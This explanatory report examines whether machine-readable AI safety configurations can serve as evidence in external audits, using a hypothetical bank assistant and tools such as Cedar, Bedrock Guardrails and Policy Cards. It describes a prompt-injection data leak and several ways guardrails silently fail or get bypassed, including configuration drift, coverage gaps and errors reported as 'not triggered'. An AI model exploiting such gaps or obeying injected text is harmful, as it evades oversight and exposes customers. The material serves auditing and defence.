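# Machine-readable safety configurations as evidence for external audits of AI deployments

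## What would an auditor have to establish about a deployment's safeguards?

An AI deployment is an AI model together with the software, settings and safeguards through which people use it. Examples include the assistant in a bank's app and a hospital's note-taking tool. Guardrails are software outside the model that checks, blocks, changes or escalates the model's inputs, outputs or actions. One guardrail might stop a message that looks like fraud, and another might hold a payment until an employee approves it.

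Many companies now define their guardrails in a safety configuration, one or more machine-readable files that list which guardrails apply and their rules and thresholds. Software then enforces them. The practice comes from cloud computing, where engineers call it policy as code.

Such a file could help people outside the company check its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent scrutiny of the leading AI developers, says that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need reliable ways to verify whether promised safeguards exist. A line that tells a filter to block every message scoring above 0.5 gives them a specific claim to check against the facts, which a promise of "strong protections" mostly does not. Checking that claim is still difficult, because several steps and usually several companies lie between the file and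 the customer it should protect.

### The path of a request

A hypothetical bank bought a branded assistant from an application company, which built it on a model from a separate supplier and runs it on a cloud host's machines. A customer writes to the assistant that she has lost her card and wants a new one sent to her sister's address.

The application receives the message and adds the customer's identity, the earlier conversation and standing instructions. An input filter then scores, from 0 to 1, how closely the message resembles attempted fraud. The filter blocks anything above 0.5, the threshold the bank has set. This message scores 0.2, so it goes on to the model. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for software developers, recommends running the filter before the model when starting the model would be costly or risky, and running the two in parallel when speed matters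 more.

The model now produces two tool calls, which are structured instructions for other software, to cancel the card and change the delivery address. The bank's rules allow the assistant to cancel a card on its own but require an employee to approve a new address. In OpenAI's version of this step, the software records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and the same run resumes once someone has approved or rejected the action. The model then writes its reply, an output filter removes anything that should not leave the bank, and the customer reads the result. At each stage the application logs the time, the score, the threshold in use and the employee's decision.

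The configuration for a deployment's safeguards can be short. The sample file in OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails software has a version field, an input section with a web-address filter and a moderation check for hate and violence, and an output section that looks for email addresses and phone numbers.

A version is one fixed state of such a file. Version control software keeps every past state, with its date and author. A version number typed by hand is weaker evidence, since an engineer can edit a threshold without changing the number. Auditors therefore prefer a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if the file changes. An auditor who received the hash in March can tell in June whether the bank has handed over the same file. The hash does not show that any server ever loaded that file. Settings on live machines tend to diverge from the official ones through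 hurried repairs or failed updates, and engineers call the growing difference configuration drift.

### Who controls each part

No single company controls the whole path. In the example, the model supplier controls the model, the application company wrote the filter and the code that calls it, the cloud host runs the machines, and the bank chooses the threshold and the approval rules.

*Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the EU AI Act's definitions, defines these parties' roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional using an AI system under its own authority. So the application company is the provider of the assistant and the bank is its deployer. If the bank had commissioned the assistant and launched it under its own name, it would be both. The model supplier is also a provider,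 of a general-purpose AI model.

Industry frameworks divide the work more finely. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) lists 243 control objectives and has separate auditing guidelines for model providers, orchestration platforms, application providers, AI customers and cloud hosts. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, requires exactly one accountable party for each component. In its worked example, a chatbot leaks personal data after a prompt injection, an attack in which someone feeds the model text written to override its instructions. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud platform is accountable for isolating its customers from one another. The application developer is accountable for the guardrails and data access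 controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the deploying organisation for deciding which data the chatbot could reach.

In its list of evidence, however, CoSAI puts "Guardrail Configs" under the platform layer, where the cloud platform and the model provider are accountable, and not under the application layer. Both placements make sense, because a platform can supply basic guardrails and an application developer can add more on top. One deployment may therefore have two or more safety configurations held by different companies, and an auditor who has a complete file from one company can still have an incomplete account of the safeguards.

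An auditor would also have to establish how far to trust the deployer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and finds that fifteen already have commercial technology behind them. But they are ready only if the deployer cooperates, and the threats Ansari considers include a deployer who lies about which model it is running. The auditor can't assume the bank will cooperate, because the bank chooses the settings, keeps the files, and is the company under audit.

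### Audits of documents, models and running systems

An auditor would need to examine the bank's files as well as test the model, because the same model can be safe in one deployment and unsafe in another. A manipulated reply from the bank's model could empty an account if the model were connected to payments with no approval rule, but it would only waste some of a reader's time if the model ran a library's catalogue search with no tools attached.

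In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences against misuse must mostly sit outside the model. For example, a phishing email is an ordinary email, and the malicious part is the linked page or attachment, which the model never receives. A model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all. They allow exceptions, such as sexual abuse material involving children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, grants many of their points but objects to the blanket statement. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its context, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgment. On either view, an auditor has to examine the deployment. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*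 (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that traditional safety engineers already assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather.

An external audit is carried out by someone independent of the companies involved. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties and reporting the results to those concerned. It proposes governance audits of the companies that design and distribute models, model audits before release, and application audits of the products that others build with them. The findings of each audit would inform the others.

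Audits of safeguards can usefully be divided by what the auditor examines. An audit of documents covers policies, approvals and configuration files, and at the bank it would find a threshold of 0.5. In an audit of a model's behaviour, testers send the model prompts and study its answers, often with none of the bank's filters in place. An audit of a running system examines what the live software did with real requests. Only this last kind can show which threshold applied to a given customer on a given day. It is also the most intrusive, because the auditor examines the company's live machines and its customers' messages.

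Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend continuous automated monitoring for fast changes such as configuration drift. Their proposal covers companies that develop frontier models but not those that only deploy or integrate other companies' models, so it would not cover the bank. They add that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

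### Five claims

Suppose the bank tells an auditor that its safeguards were in force throughout last week. That statement bundles together five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The bank declared these safeguards.
2. The bank installed the declared version.
3. Every request passed through it.
4. The records are complete and unaltered.
5. The safeguards worked.

Suppose customers complain that the filter blocks honest questions about large transfers. On Tuesday an engineer raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 so that the filter stops only the most suspicious messages, and on Friday she changes it back. When the auditor asks for the configuration the following Monday, it shows a threshold of 0.5.

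The change by itself makes none of the claims false. They would all be true if the bank saved the looser file as a new version, told the auditor, installed it on every server, sent every message through the filter and kept full logs, and if every fraud attempt that week scored above 0.9. The auditor may think 0.9 is a reckless setting, but the bank would have told the truth. Starting from that case, altering a single detail is enough to make any one of the claims false.

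The declaration is false if the bank hands over the 0.5 file as its configuration for the whole week. The servers ran each day's official version and the filter caught the fraud, but the bank has misstated which version was official on Wednesday. Hashes help only if someone outside the bank received each new version's hash at the time.

Installation fails if the engineer changed the number directly on the live servers without changing the file. The official file then shows 0.5 on all seven days and its hash never changes, while the filter lets through everything up to 0.9. This is called configuration drift. Because the drift is gone by Friday evening, an auditor who inspects the servers on Monday will find that they match the file. The log could still reveal the drift if it records the threshold the filter actually used.

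An auditor would also have to establish coverage, the share of requests or actions that actually passed through the declared guardrails. Coverage can fail even when the file and the servers agree. For example, messages from an old version of the phone app might take a route that bypasses the filter. The log would still accurately list those messages, with no score beside them, and no fraud would result if no fraudster happened to use the old app.

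An auditor who read only the policy settings for Microsoft's Copilot Chat in early 2026 would have found nothing wrong, even though the assistant was processing emails the policy was meant to block. Customers had configured the policy to stop it from processing emails with confidential labels. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a code error let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, while other folders appeared unaffected. Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft's advisory on the cause dates from 3 February. The exposure was probably wider than two folders suggest, since sent messages often include the emails they answer, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes.

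Coverage can also have gaps by design. In OpenAI's toolkit for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. In OpenAI's Guardrails software, a check can fail to run, for example because the configuration file names an invalid model. By default, the software then lets the request continue and returns the same "not triggered" value as when a check finds no problem. An auditor could not tell from a log of those values whether a check had failed to run or had found no problem.

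The records are incomplete if someone deletes Wednesday's entries or a full disk stops logging for six hours. Customers are no less protected, but the auditor loses the best evidence of what the servers ran and which messages the filter checked, so even true claims become impossible to prove. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* mentions criticism the previous September over a Copilot glitch that allowed false audit logs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 12* will require automatic logging for some systems, from December 2027 at the earliest.

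Finally, the bank can do everything it declared and still fail its customers. On Wednesday a fraudster's message scores 0.7, the filter passes it as configured, a busy employee approves the new address, and the card goes to a thief. The stricter threshold would have stopped that message, but not one from a second fraudster whose politer wording scored 0.3. To judge how often fraud will get through, an auditor needs tests with known attacks and a count of the frauds that succeeded, because no file, hash or log entry can establish this in advance. The complaints that prompted Tuesday's change are also evidence, because turning away honest customers is another way for the filter to fail.

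## What does a machine-readable safety configuration contain?

A safety configuration can contain three kinds of rule. Some set an exact condition on an action, such as requiring an employee's approval for a new delivery address. Others set a threshold on the score from a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. The rest are policies in ordinary language that a model reads and applies. The bank's assistant could use all three. An auditor can predict from an exact condition what the software will do with a given request, but has to run the model to find out how it will apply a policy in ordinary language.

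### Exact conditions

Exact conditions suit actions, because a tool call has named fields, such as the amount and the payee, that a rule can refer to. Cedar is a language for writing permissions. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids requests depending on who is asking, what they want to do, and what they want to do it to. This example from Cedar's documentation stops anyone who has not signed in with multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone:

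```
forbid ( principal, action, resource )
unless {
  context.authentication.usedMFA
};
```

This policy permits nothing by itself. Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and one matching "forbid" policy overrides all matching "permit" policies. Two people who have the policies and the facts of a request should therefore always agree on whether it is allowed.

A policy written in a language that denies access by default can still be permissive. Keycard, an access-control product that follows Cedar's logic, comes with a default policy that permits every authenticated user to reach every resource. An auditor who knew only that a company used a "default deny" language could badly overestimate how much access the company restricted.

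Exact conditions can also apply to text. NeMo Guardrails is open-source guardrail software from NVIDIA, and Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains how to run it on Red Hat's AI platform. One sample file blocks US Social Security numbers by their pattern of digits:

```
regex_detection:
  input:
    patterns:
      - "\\d{3}-\\d{2}-\\d{4}"
```

The last line matches three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits, so it catches 123-45-6789 but misses the same number typed with spaces. A separate list in the file, under the heading "flows", determines which checks run, so a file can contain a pattern that the software never uses.

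Some exact rules are written in program code. In an example from Red Hat, a custom check blocks messages of more than 100 words. The main configuration file contains only the check's name, and the number 100 is in a separate Python file. An auditor who hashed only the main file would miss a change in the limit from 100 words to 10,000.

Permission languages also leave out some rules that companies care about. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that may install software on condition that it notifies the head of security. Cedar can permit the installation, but it has no construct for the duty to notify. It also cannot give a particular permission priority over a prohibition, which a company might want when its compliance office approves a data export that company policy normally forbids. Joshi and colleagues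 built a prototype that handles both. An auditor of a company that uses Cedar should expect to find such duties in another file, if they are in a file at all.

### Classifier thresholds

Amazon Bedrock is a service for running AI models on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. Its guardrails rely heavily on classifiers. According to AWS's *CreateGuardrail*, a customer can filter hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attacks on the prompt. The customer can also ban topics or words, block or mask personal information, and catch answers that a source document does not support. Pulumi's *Guardrail* (2026), a manual page for a tool that sets up cloud services from code, includes a filter with these settings:

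```
inputStrength: "MEDIUM",
outputStrength: "MEDIUM",
type: "HATE",
```

The classifier first rates its confidence that a message is hateful. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* gives four possible ratings: none, low, medium and high. The strength setting then determines how confident the classifier must be before the filter acts. An auditor can see that the bank chose "MEDIUM", but which messages the filter will block depends on the classifier, which is not in the file.

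The same threshold can have different effects with different classifiers. Bedrock offers two safeguard tiers, Classic and Standard, which perform differently. For the check for unsupported answers, AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* suggests that customers might stay on Classic if they tuned their thresholds there and have not re-tested them on Standard. A customer who changed the tier but kept the same thresholds could end up with a stricter or looser guardrail. The tier also determines which languages the filters support. Classic supports only English, French and Spanish, so the tier might matter more than the filter strength for a bank with many Polish-speaking customers.

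Each Bedrock filter also has separate on/off switches for inputs and outputs. A filter can be set to a high strength in the file and still be off, so an auditor has to check the switches as well as the strength settings.

### Policies in ordinary language

For rules that are hard to express as a pattern or a score, NeMo Guardrails can use a model as a judge. In Red Hat's sample, the file contains a short company policy, a slot for the user's message, and a question about whether to block the message, which the judge must answer with yes or no. One line of the policy is that messages "should not share sensitive or personal information". Taken literally, this would block the bank's customer who wanted a new card sent to her sister's address, although the bank can't send the card without the address. A sensible judge might allow her request, but nothing in the file determines whether it will.

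*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes a system that writes such policies automatically from documents that software teams already have. A model reads an application's requirements, design documents and code, and copies out each sentence that sets a security rule. It sorts the rules into four groups: inputs the application should accept, inputs it should reject, outputs it should give, and outputs it must not give. A second model checks this work. The system then adds any relevant examples, taken only from the documents, and links each rule to its source sentence. Kholkar and Ahuja call the result a policy tree.

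Next, the system turns the tree into a prompt that contains the rules and the labelled examples. A security engineer approves the prompt, rejects it or asks for changes. Once the prompt is in use, a model applies it to each message and returns a classification with a one-sentence reason. By default, ordinary software then blocks messages classified as outside the rules and allows the rest. It can also raise an alert.

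One of the two test applications was a human resources assistant. Its prompt allows support tickets only if they contain no personal data. The prompt's examples of tickets to reject are one with an employee's name and ID number and one about a broken coffee machine, which contains no personal data but is unrelated to human resources.

The prompt lists email addresses among the personal data that users must remove. Yet in Kholkar and Ahuja's table of sample decisions, the system allows a message containing the address sample@gmail.com and gives "Anonymised PII" (personally identifiable information) as the reason. Perhaps it treated the address as an obvious placeholder. An auditor with only the prompt would probably have expected the system to block the message.

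For an auditor, the most useful part of this method is the link from each rule back to its source, because the auditor can use it to compare what the designers wrote with what the guardrail enforces. But the extraction missed many rules. OpenAI's o1, the best of the four models in the main comparison, found 53% of the rules that security engineers had identified in the human resources documents, and 19% of those for a security operations assistant. A human reviewer may not find the missing rules, since it is easier to correct a written rule than to notice an omission.

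Accuracy also depends on which model acts as the judge. Using the prompts for the human resources assistant, GPT-4o classified 73% of test inputs correctly, while the much smaller Gemma 1B classified only 40% correctly. These models are old and current ones would probably do better, but the gap shows how much an auditor would miss by reading the policy without knowing which model applies it.

### Numbered versions

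An auditor needs to know which version of a configuration the company is declaring. In Bedrock, every new guardrail starts as a working draft, whose version field always contains the word "DRAFT". Once satisfied with the draft, the customer runs a separate command, documented in AWS's *CreateGuardrailVersion*, that takes a snapshot and returns a version number. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* tells customers to have their live application call a numbered version.

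Because Bedrock assigns the version number, a bank engineer who loosened a filter in the draft would not change version 7. The auditor still has to find out which version the application calls, because customers can switch between versions. Customers can also delete versions, so the relevant one may be gone when an auditor arrives months later.

The prototype by Joshi and colleagues records a hash of its loaded policies each time it permits or refuses an action. An auditor can then check which rules were in effect for a particular decision without relying on anyone's memory of when the company switched versions.

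### Policy Cards

A Bedrock guardrail or a set of Cedar policies covers only part of what an auditor would want to read. The duty to record a customer's consent, the list of events to log and the name of the person who approves changes usually sit in other documents. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes putting all of this into one file for each deployed AI agent. The file uses JSON, a common text format for structured data. A schema, which is a formal template, requires ten sections:

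| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| meta | Name, owner, version number, and dates of creation, review and validity |
| scope | The application, the people it affects and the jurisdictions it runs in |
| applicable_policies | Laws, standards and internal policies that apply |
| controls | Rules that allow, deny or escalate actions, and any exceptions |
| obligations | Duties such as recording consent or notifying users |
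| monitoring | Events and data fields to log, warning thresholds and review dates |
| kpis_thresholds | Performance targets, and failures serious enough to trigger a review |
| change_management | Approvals for changes and a plan for reversing them |
| assurance_mapping | Codes that link the card to clauses of outside standards and laws |
| references | Links to related documents, such as risk assessments |

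Exceptions need an approver, a justification and an expiry date. In Mavračić's example for a medical triage assistant, a remote clinic can override a rule for up to 12 hours if two people approve. The example for a bank's payments agent sets a target of 1% for payment attempts that end up violating the policy, measured over 30 days. An auditor with good logs could check whether the bank met this target and ask why it considers 1% acceptable.

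A validator program checks each card before deployment. It confirms that every required section is present, that the card contains no undefined fields, and that identifiers and dates have the right format. Every rule must have one of the three permitted effects. The card must also name at least one critical failure and at least one clause from each of the EU AI Act, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework.

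Other checks compare one part of the card with another. A card cannot expire before it takes effect. The company must keep its logs at least as long as the interval between reviews. The payments card meets this requirement, with 90 days of logs and a review every 14 days. The data listed in the monitoring section must match the evidence that the rules and obligations require. Mistakes like these are easy to miss in prose. A 40-page policy might require on page 6 that every escalation have a reference number but omit that number from the list of logged data on page 31, and nobody would notice until an auditor asked for it.

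The validator is much less useful for judging whether the rules are any good. In the abridged schema that Mavračić prints, a rule's condition can be any string of text, and none of the checks he describes compares one rule with another. The clause codes are also weak evidence, because a card that cites a clause of the EU AI Act passes whether or not the bank complies with that clause.

Mavračić places the card in a three-stage cycle of "declare", "do" and "audit". In the first stage, the validator checks the card and compliance staff can approve it. A registry, such as a version control system, then stores the version number, hash, critical thresholds and any exceptions. Every later change creates a new version that needs approval. In the second stage, software between the agent and its tools compares each attempted action with the card. It allows, denies or escalates the action and logs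 the time, the rule and the outcome. In the third stage, auditors or automated tools replay the logged events to check whether the decisions followed the card. They can also test the system with invented cases, such as a burst of fraudulent payments, while it runs under the same card.

Mavračić is less clear about who enforces the rules. He describes both gateways outside the agent and agents that read their own cards and decide whether an action is permitted. A gateway will evaluate "risk score below 0.70" the same way every time. If the agent's model reads the card instead, it interprets even an exact condition as it would a policy written in ordinary language, and an auditor can no longer predict the outcome from the file. Joshi and colleagues keep the decision entirely outside the model for this reason, noting that informing a model about its guardrails does not guarantee that it will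 comply with them.

The evidence for Policy Cards consists of worked examples. Mavračić wrote cards for payments, medical triage and military mission planning, among others, and reports that the validator accepts them. This is good evidence that one format can hold rules from different fields. It was not a field trial, so it doesn't show whether a bank with a Policy Card breaks its own rules less often, or whether its auditors find more. The company's web page, *Policy Cards*, advertises workshops and pilot projects but reports no results from any.

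### Three payment rules

The payments example shows how much an auditor can learn from exact rules, and also what can go wrong with them. Mavračić prints three rules for an agent that starts payments through the UK's Faster Payments system. In plain English, they are:

- **Allow** a payment if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the device's trust score is at least 0.5, there is no sanctions match, the amount is at most 2,000, and the customer has paid this payee before.
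- **Escalate** it to a person if the risk score is 0.70 or more, the device's trust score is below 0.5, the location does not match, the payee is new and the amount is at least 1,000, or the payee's screening score is at least 0.6 but below 0.8.
- **Deny** it if the customer has not passed identity checks, there is a sanctions match, the system has flagged a mule account (one used to move stolen money), or a tamper check has failed.

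These rules let routine payments through, send suspicious ones to a person and stop prohibited ones. They look less complete when we try them on actual payments. Every payment in the table below has a low risk score, a trusted device and a customer who has passed the identity checks, and nothing else is wrong unless the table mentions it.

| Payment | Rules that match |
|---|---|
| 300 to a known payee | Allow |
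| 5,000 to a known payee | None |
| 400 to a new payee | None |
| 300 to a known payee, with a location mismatch | Allow and escalate |
| 300 to a known payee, with a mule account flag | Allow and deny |

The payment of 5,000 is too large for the first rule, and the second rule sets no limit for known payees. The payment of 400 fails the first rule because the payee is new, but the second rule applies to new payees only for payments of 1,000 or more.

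It is also odd that a screening score of 0.7 triggers escalation and 0.85 does not, since the higher score is presumably more worrying. The bank's screening software probably reports any score of 0.8 or above as a sanctions match, which would trigger a denial. But that link is not in the three rules, so an auditor would have to confirm it.

A program can find all such cases without anyone having to think of them. The rules distinguish only three ranges of amounts, for example: under 1,000, from 1,000 to 2,000, and above 2,000. Counting only the differences that matter to the rules, there are 2,304 kinds of payment. Four of them match no rule, and 44 match "allow" and at least one other rule. Some of these combinations may never occur, but the program gives the bank a complete list to review. Nobody could produce such a list from a policy that told staff to "escalate unusual payments".

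These cases may not be gaps. Mavračić says the three rules are a selection, and the full card, which he has placed in a public repository, could contain others. It could also set a default for when no rule matches and an order of precedence for when several do. An auditor should check the full card for all of these, because its contents are unclear from the paper. The paper's abridged definition of a rule has no field for a priority or a default. According to a passage on ethical rules, the schema allows explicit precedence, but Mavračić leaves to future work a formal account of how software should evaluate a card.

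Other systems settle the matter explicitly, but in different ways. ai-tool-guard's *Policy*, from a small open-source project, ranks "deny" above "require approval" and "require approval" above "allow", so the payment with a location mismatch would go to a person. Rampart's *policy structure*, from another small project, includes a line for the default action, which the sample file sets to "allow". That default would allow the payment of 5,000, whereas Cedar's would refuse it. An auditor who had the three rules but not the default therefore could not tell whether the bank would make the payment. The file that the auditor receives may not contain the default that applies, because in Rampart a company-wide default overrides the one in a project's own file.

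### What the files leave out

Even a file with consistent rules and a clear default usually omits several things that affect how well customers are protected, including the classifier's version. Bedrock's format has a field for the tier but none for the version. If AWS retrained the classifier, the filter would begin to block different messages, but the bank's file and its hash would stay the same. The bank could not fix this by keeping better records, since only AWS knows when it changes the classifier.

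Red Hat's samples identify the judge models by name and web address, also without a version. In one sample, the main model's name is a placeholder that the software fills in from a separate store of passwords and settings, so someone could swap the model without changing the configuration file.

Safety configurations also often omit the system prompt, the application's standing instructions to the model. Bedrock's guardrail format, for example, has no field for it. If the bank's system prompt tells the model never to discuss another customer's account, an engineer could delete that line without changing the guardrail file.

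The bank's file won't list the model supplier's safeguards either. The supplier may have trained the model to refuse certain requests or may run its own filters, and it may change both without telling the bank. Some omissions make a deployment look less protected than it is. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes guardrails that a company can set for its whole organisation, for one account or for a single application. Bedrock enforces all of them together, so an auditor who read only the application's guardrail might report a filter as missing when the organisation's guardrail supplied it.

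Perhaps the most serious omission is what happens when a guardrail fails to respond. If the fraud filter times out, the application can block the message or let it through unchecked. Bedrock's format has no setting for this. Red Hat's checking service can return "error" as well as "success" and "blocked", but how to handle an error is left to the application that called it. The behavior is therefore set in the application's code, which the auditor may not have. OpenAI's Guardrails software lets the request continue by default, as the previous section described, while the prototype by Joshi and colleagues refuses the action after any timeout, internal error or missing rule. Two banks with identical filters and thresholds could thus give their customers very different protection when the filter is overloaded.

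Missing data can cause the same problem for exact conditions. In Cedar, a policy does not match if its condition depends on a missing attribute. This is safe when the policy permits something, because the request then lacks permission, but when the policy forbids something, the prohibition no longer applies. If the fraud system was down and sent no flag, a rule against payments to flagged mule accounts would not block the payment, which would go ahead if another policy permitted it.

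A complete set of files may not show which rules applied to a given customer. In an example from Red Hat, one guardrail service holds a strict default configuration and a lenient one, and any request can select the lenient one by name. An auditor could read both files, verify both hashes and confirm that the strict configuration was the default, and still not know how many of last week's requests used the lenient one.

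## How does cloud compliance check configurations by machine?

Companies that run services in the cloud had to prove which settings were in force long before AI models had safety configurations. They have automated much of this work with policy as code, which means writing rules that software can test and enforce, such as "no storage bucket may be public".

A bucket is a container for files on a cloud service. Suppose the bank keeps scans of its customers' passports in one. If an engineer makes the bucket public, anyone on the internet with the address can download the scans. The setting has a definite value that software can read, so the bank doesn't have to rely on an employee remembering to check it.

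### From a written rule to a live setting

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source program for checking rules like this one. It takes a policy, written in a language called Rego, and a description of a system in JSON, and it returns a decision. A simplified policy for buckets could look like this:

```
package storage

deny contains bucket.name if {
  some bucket in input.buckets
  bucket.acl == "public-read"
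}
```

OPA goes through every bucket in the description. Each bucket has an access control list, or ACL, which determines who may use it. If the ACL is "public-read", OPA adds the bucket's name to a list called "deny". If "deny" is empty at the end, all the buckets passed.

Engineers test the policy before they use it. Each test pairs an invented description with the answer OPA should give. For example, if a test describes a public bucket called "passport-scans", that name should appear in the list. If a test describes only a private bucket, the list should be empty. A single command runs all the tests, so the bank can repeat them whenever anyone edits the policy.

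The bank can then enforce the policy when it changes its systems. Many companies describe their buckets, servers and networks in files, a practice called infrastructure as code. Before a change goes live, a tool such as Terraform works out what the change would create, alter or delete, and can write out this plan as JSON. The bank's release software sends the plan to OPA and stops the release if the "deny" list contains anything. OPA only returns the decision, so if an engineer removes the step that calls OPA, or the release software doesn't act on the decision, the public bucket goes live anyway.

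This check also covers only the changes that go through the release process. An engineer with the right permissions can make a bucket public by hand on the cloud platform's website, and it will still be listed as private in the bank's files. To catch this configuration drift, the bank has to compare its rule with the live setting.

On Amazon's cloud platform, a service called AWS Config reads the settings of a customer's resources through the platform's programming interface, keeps a history of them and evaluates them against rules. Amazon supplies a ready-made rule that checks for publicly readable buckets. The rule takes account of the bucket's ACL, its bucket policy (a separate document that can also grant access) and a "Block Public Access" setting that can override both. AWS Config runs the rule on a schedule and whenever a bucket's settings change, and it marks each bucket as compliant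 or noncompliant. It doesn't close a public bucket unless the customer has set up an automatic repair.

The history can expose temporary changes like the one to the bank's fraud filter. If an engineer made a bucket public on Tuesday and private again on Friday, an auditor arriving the next Monday could look up Wednesday's setting. The auditor wouldn't need to trust the bank's files, because the record comes from Amazon, which runs the storage. With read-only access to the bank's account, the auditor could run the query without the bank's help.

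The bank still controls part of this record. It chooses which kinds of resources AWS Config covers, and it can switch the recording off, although the platform's signed logs of account activity may show that it did. It can also choose daily instead of continuous recording, in which case the history might not show that a bucket was public for two hours.

### What a passing check can miss

The Rego policy above fails to catch some public buckets. It tests only for "public-read", so it passes a bucket set to "public-read-write", which lets strangers change the files as well as read them. It also ignores bucket policies, so it passes a bucket made public by one. Both of the bank's tests would still succeed, because whoever wrote them had the same case in mind as whoever wrote the Rego policy.

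The third fault is harder to notice. If the description contains no buckets, the "deny" list is empty and the check passes, which is correct for a company that has no buckets. Suppose the bank also runs the policy every night on a list of its live buckets, and the program that collects the list loses its access and returns nothing. The next morning's report will show no public buckets, whether or not any exist. OpenAI's Guardrails software similarly reports a check that fails with an error as "not triggered" by default.

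A check can also work correctly and pass while the data is at risk. In 2019 an attacker copied personal data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from storage that Capital One, an American bank, rented from Amazon. A misconfigured firewall let her obtain credentials to read the storage buckets. The attack would have worked on private buckets, so a check for public ones would not have caught it. Capital One already had expertise in automated checks, as its engineers had created Cloud Custodian, a popular open-source tool for policy as code.

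A rule limiting what each set of credentials can read might have reduced the damage. Companies can keep adding such rules, but someone has to think of each one. An outsider who receives a report that all checks passed therefore needs to know which checks the company ran, which resources they covered and how they handled missing data. Having every company work from the same list of requirements would also help.

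### A common format for security controls

NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes such a list, a catalogue called SP 800-53 with more than a thousand security controls, each with its own identifier. Control AC-3, for example, requires systems to enforce access rules, and a bucket that exposed passport scans to the public would probably violate it.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, uses this catalogue to vet cloud services for federal agencies. In its older process, Rev5, the company that sells the cloud service, which FedRAMP calls the "provider" whether or not AI is involved, writes a security plan that explains how it meets each control. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) reports that these plans often run to 800 or 1,000 pages or more. An independent assessor then audits the service, and an agency decides whether to authorise it.

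In 2016, NIST and FedRAMP began developing a machine-readable alternative, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). It gives a fixed structure to the control catalogue, the selection of controls that applies to a service, the provider's security plan and the assessor's results. Because these all use the same identifiers, software can trace a control such as AC-3 from the original requirement to the provider's claim and then to the assessor's finding. Otherwise, a person would have to search through Word documents to do this.

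In a proposal from early 2026, FedRAMP reported that none of the submissions for the more than 100 Rev5 authorisations it processed in 2025 used OSCAL. It described a chicken-and-egg problem, in which agencies had no machine-readable packages because providers weren't required to produce them. It also said that industry usually adopts whatever reduces cost and complexity, which suggests that providers didn't expect OSCAL to do either.

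Wider use of OSCAL would not have made the plans more accurate. The entry for AC-3 can be valid OSCAL even if it says "access is restricted appropriately" and the person who wrote it never checked the bucket. FedRAMP therefore distinguished machine-readable data from what it calls deterministic telemetry, which is verifiable data taken directly from an authoritative source so that someone else could reproduce the observation. A bucket setting read by AWS Config seems to qualify, but text from a generative AI model does not, even if it is accurate.

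The worry about paperwork dates back to at least 1990, when NIST reviewed federal agencies' security plans and could not tell whether they were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement".

### FedRAMP 20x

In March 2025 the government announced a reform called FedRAMP 20x, which relies much more on evidence from live systems. The law already required FedRAMP to find a way to automate security assessments. In its April 2025 draft of the new requirements, FedRAMP argued that producing and reviewing documents automatically would not be enough to comply.

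The new process replaces the control-by-control plan with Key Security Indicators. Each one describes a capability that a secure cloud service should have, and providers choose how to demonstrate it. FedRAMP designed the indicators so that software could often derive a true-or-false answer from technical settings. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025), the version for the second pilot, includes one on limiting users and devices to the resources they need. A check for public buckets could be part of the evidence for it. Another indicator requires the provider to keep testing its configurations, especially infrastructure as code.

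Some indicators are poorly suited to automated configuration checks. One calls for providers to keep reviewing whether their executives support the organisation's security objectives, and no cloud platform has a setting for that. Providers in the pilot had to describe both their manual and automated checks and give clear criteria for passing and failing.

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer a pilot. The 20x rules are part of the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which FedRAMP also publishes as JSON so that providers' software can read the requirements and deadlines. There are four classes of certification, and the stricter ones require more automation. FedRAMP (2026) sets the number of automated methods for checking each indicator, and FedRAMP's *Certification Package Overview* (2026) sets how often a provider must update its evidence.

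| Class | Closest older level | Automated methods per indicator | Updates at least every |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | Optional | 3 months (recommended) |
| B | Low | 1 (recommended) | Month |
| C | Moderate | 2 | 2 weeks |
| D | High | 4 | Week |

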